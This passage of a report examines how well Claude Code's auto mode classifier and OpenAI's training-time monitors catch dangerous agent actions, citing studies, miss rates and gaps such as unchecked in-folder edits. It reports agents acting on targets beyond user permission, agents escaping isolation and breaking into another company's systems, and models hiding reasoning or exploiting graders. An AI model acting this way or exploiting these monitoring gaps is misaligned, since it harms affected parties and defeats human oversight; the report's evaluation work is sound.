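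A test of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text in a website or file to try to take control of the agent, provides weaker evidence about the classifier. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 attacks against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with the permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, about two of the 2,160 attacks would have succeeded without auto mode, so the classifier had very few successful attacks to prevent.

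### Ambiguous requests

An independent test produced far worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for an agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests made the limits of the user's permission hard to judge. In one, the user mentions "my stale job for ticket 4812", but a colleague's job on the cluster has almost the same name. A fixed rule determined which targets the agent could touch, and another language model compared each action with that rule. A person who checked 50 of the model's judgements agreed with 44.

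The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected targets outside the user's permission, and auto mode let through 115 of those 142, or 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

Some of these misses happened because auto mode does not check edits inside the project folder. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files there, and when the agent could not find the usual command, it edited the lists instead. Auto mode let through all 51 of these unauthorised edits. The classifier judged the other 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 (70%). If it had also judged the edits and missed the same proportion, the total miss rate would have fallen only from 81% to 70%.

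How often the exemption causes harm depends on where a project keeps its records. Editing a local list would not cancel a job if the real list were on a server. The exemption is more serious when project files control live equipment, as in many server management systems. A later program may then apply an edit before anyone reviews it. The exemption was still in place in October 2026, when *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, tested a newer version of Claude Code.

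False blocks also rose, to 32% of the authorised actions the classifier judged, so changing the threshold alone would not solve the problem. The classifier blocked more when the request concerned important systems. The overall miss rate was 75%, compared with 88% for low-impact targets, and the false-block rate was 35%, compared with 9%. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier responds to signs of risk, such as a command that affects many targets, instead of checking whether the user authorised each target. It could not easily check this because it never receives the results that show who owns a job.

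The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 38 when the same model ran with no checks. With one run per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

The table brings together the miss rates from these tests.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real cases from Anthropic's employees, March | 52 | 17% |
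| Ambiguous requests, all actions, April | 142 | 81% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier judged, April | 91 | 70% |
| Clearly dangerous planted commands, August | 1,053 | 11% |

Anthropic strengthened the classifier between the spring and August, so some of the variation may come from different versions. But the March and April results were only weeks apart, and Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, which is presumably less common in ordinary use. Auto mode therefore has no single miss rate that a developer could apply to a new workplace. A team whose requests are often vague will probably see more misses than one that gives exact commands, though nobody has measured how many more.

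Ji and colleagues did not test people on the same requests. A user who remembers which job is theirs might catch many of the actions that the classifier allowed, but one who approves without reading would catch none.

### Where a person should still review

Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends running the feature in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. In August, Anthropic repeated that users should personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on.

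This advice is compatible with an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, if reviewing a high-stakes action is a different task from answering routine requests. Participants answered dozens of requests while trying to do something else. A person who reviews one database change a week can check what it will delete, ask the agent to explain it and take as long as necessary. The experiment does not show how well such a careful reviewer would do, and it gives no support for returning every command to the user.

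Auto mode returns to the user when a session has many blocks, regardless of the stakes of any one action. If the classifier wrongly passes a single deletion, no person will be asked to approve it. A company that wants a person to review such changes has to arrange this separately, for example by denying the agent access to the production database, which also works when the classifier misses a harmful action.

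### Monitoring agents in training

Developers of the most capable language models now also use automated monitors during reinforcement learning. As in auto mode, software checks the agent's behaviour continuously and people respond to alarms. But much of the checking happens after an action has taken effect, so the monitors limit damage that a blocker would have prevented.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at or above a certain level of capability. The company had previously monitored only some of this training. In the system it describes, simple classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If a breach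 of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The default is therefore to stop when people are unsure. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to reach them, so as much as an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and an agent can take a great many actions in that time. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches, but people only have to examine the alarms.

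OpenAI later described changes to this system. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the most advanced training runs now skip the simple classifiers, and a language model reviews all their activity at regular points. In other uses, the system sends a random 5% of the activity that passed the first check for further review. Unlike a review of flagged activity, this can reveal some of the dangers that the first check missed. But a 5% sample contains, on average, only one in 20 of those dangers, so it is more useful for estimating the miss rate than for preventing any particular accident.

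The company tested the system on recorded activity from a July 2026 incident in which its agents left their isolated environment and later broke into another company's systems. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents got out and more than 30 hours before the break-in, which would have left people ample time to intervene. But the designers knew about the incident when they built the system, so the replay provides little evidence about how well the system would detect dangers they have not seen.

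OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that rigor is harder to achieve for AI, because new abilities bring new complexity. For a monitor, the argument would have to explain why the monitor's test cases cover the dangers that a more capable agent might produce, and could not rest only on a low miss rate on past cases.

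The same guidelines call for live monitoring that misses very little, an alert to a person on call and an automatic pause before harm occurs, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An automatic pause would remove the wait for a human decision, but it still depends on the monitor detecting the problem. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training than after release, because it is less certain during training how the model will behave. It also believes that frontier models should train without live internet access.

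OpenAI's monitors read the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic deliberately withholds from auto mode's classifier. Reasoning can reveal a harmful plan before any single action looks dangerous. But if automated graders could also read it during training, the agent might learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still acting on them, so OpenAI recommends hiding the reasoning from those graders. The guidelines also recommend penalising models that exploit weaknesses in their training environments, although training could still favour exploits that the grader misses, as happened with the blocker in Road Runner.
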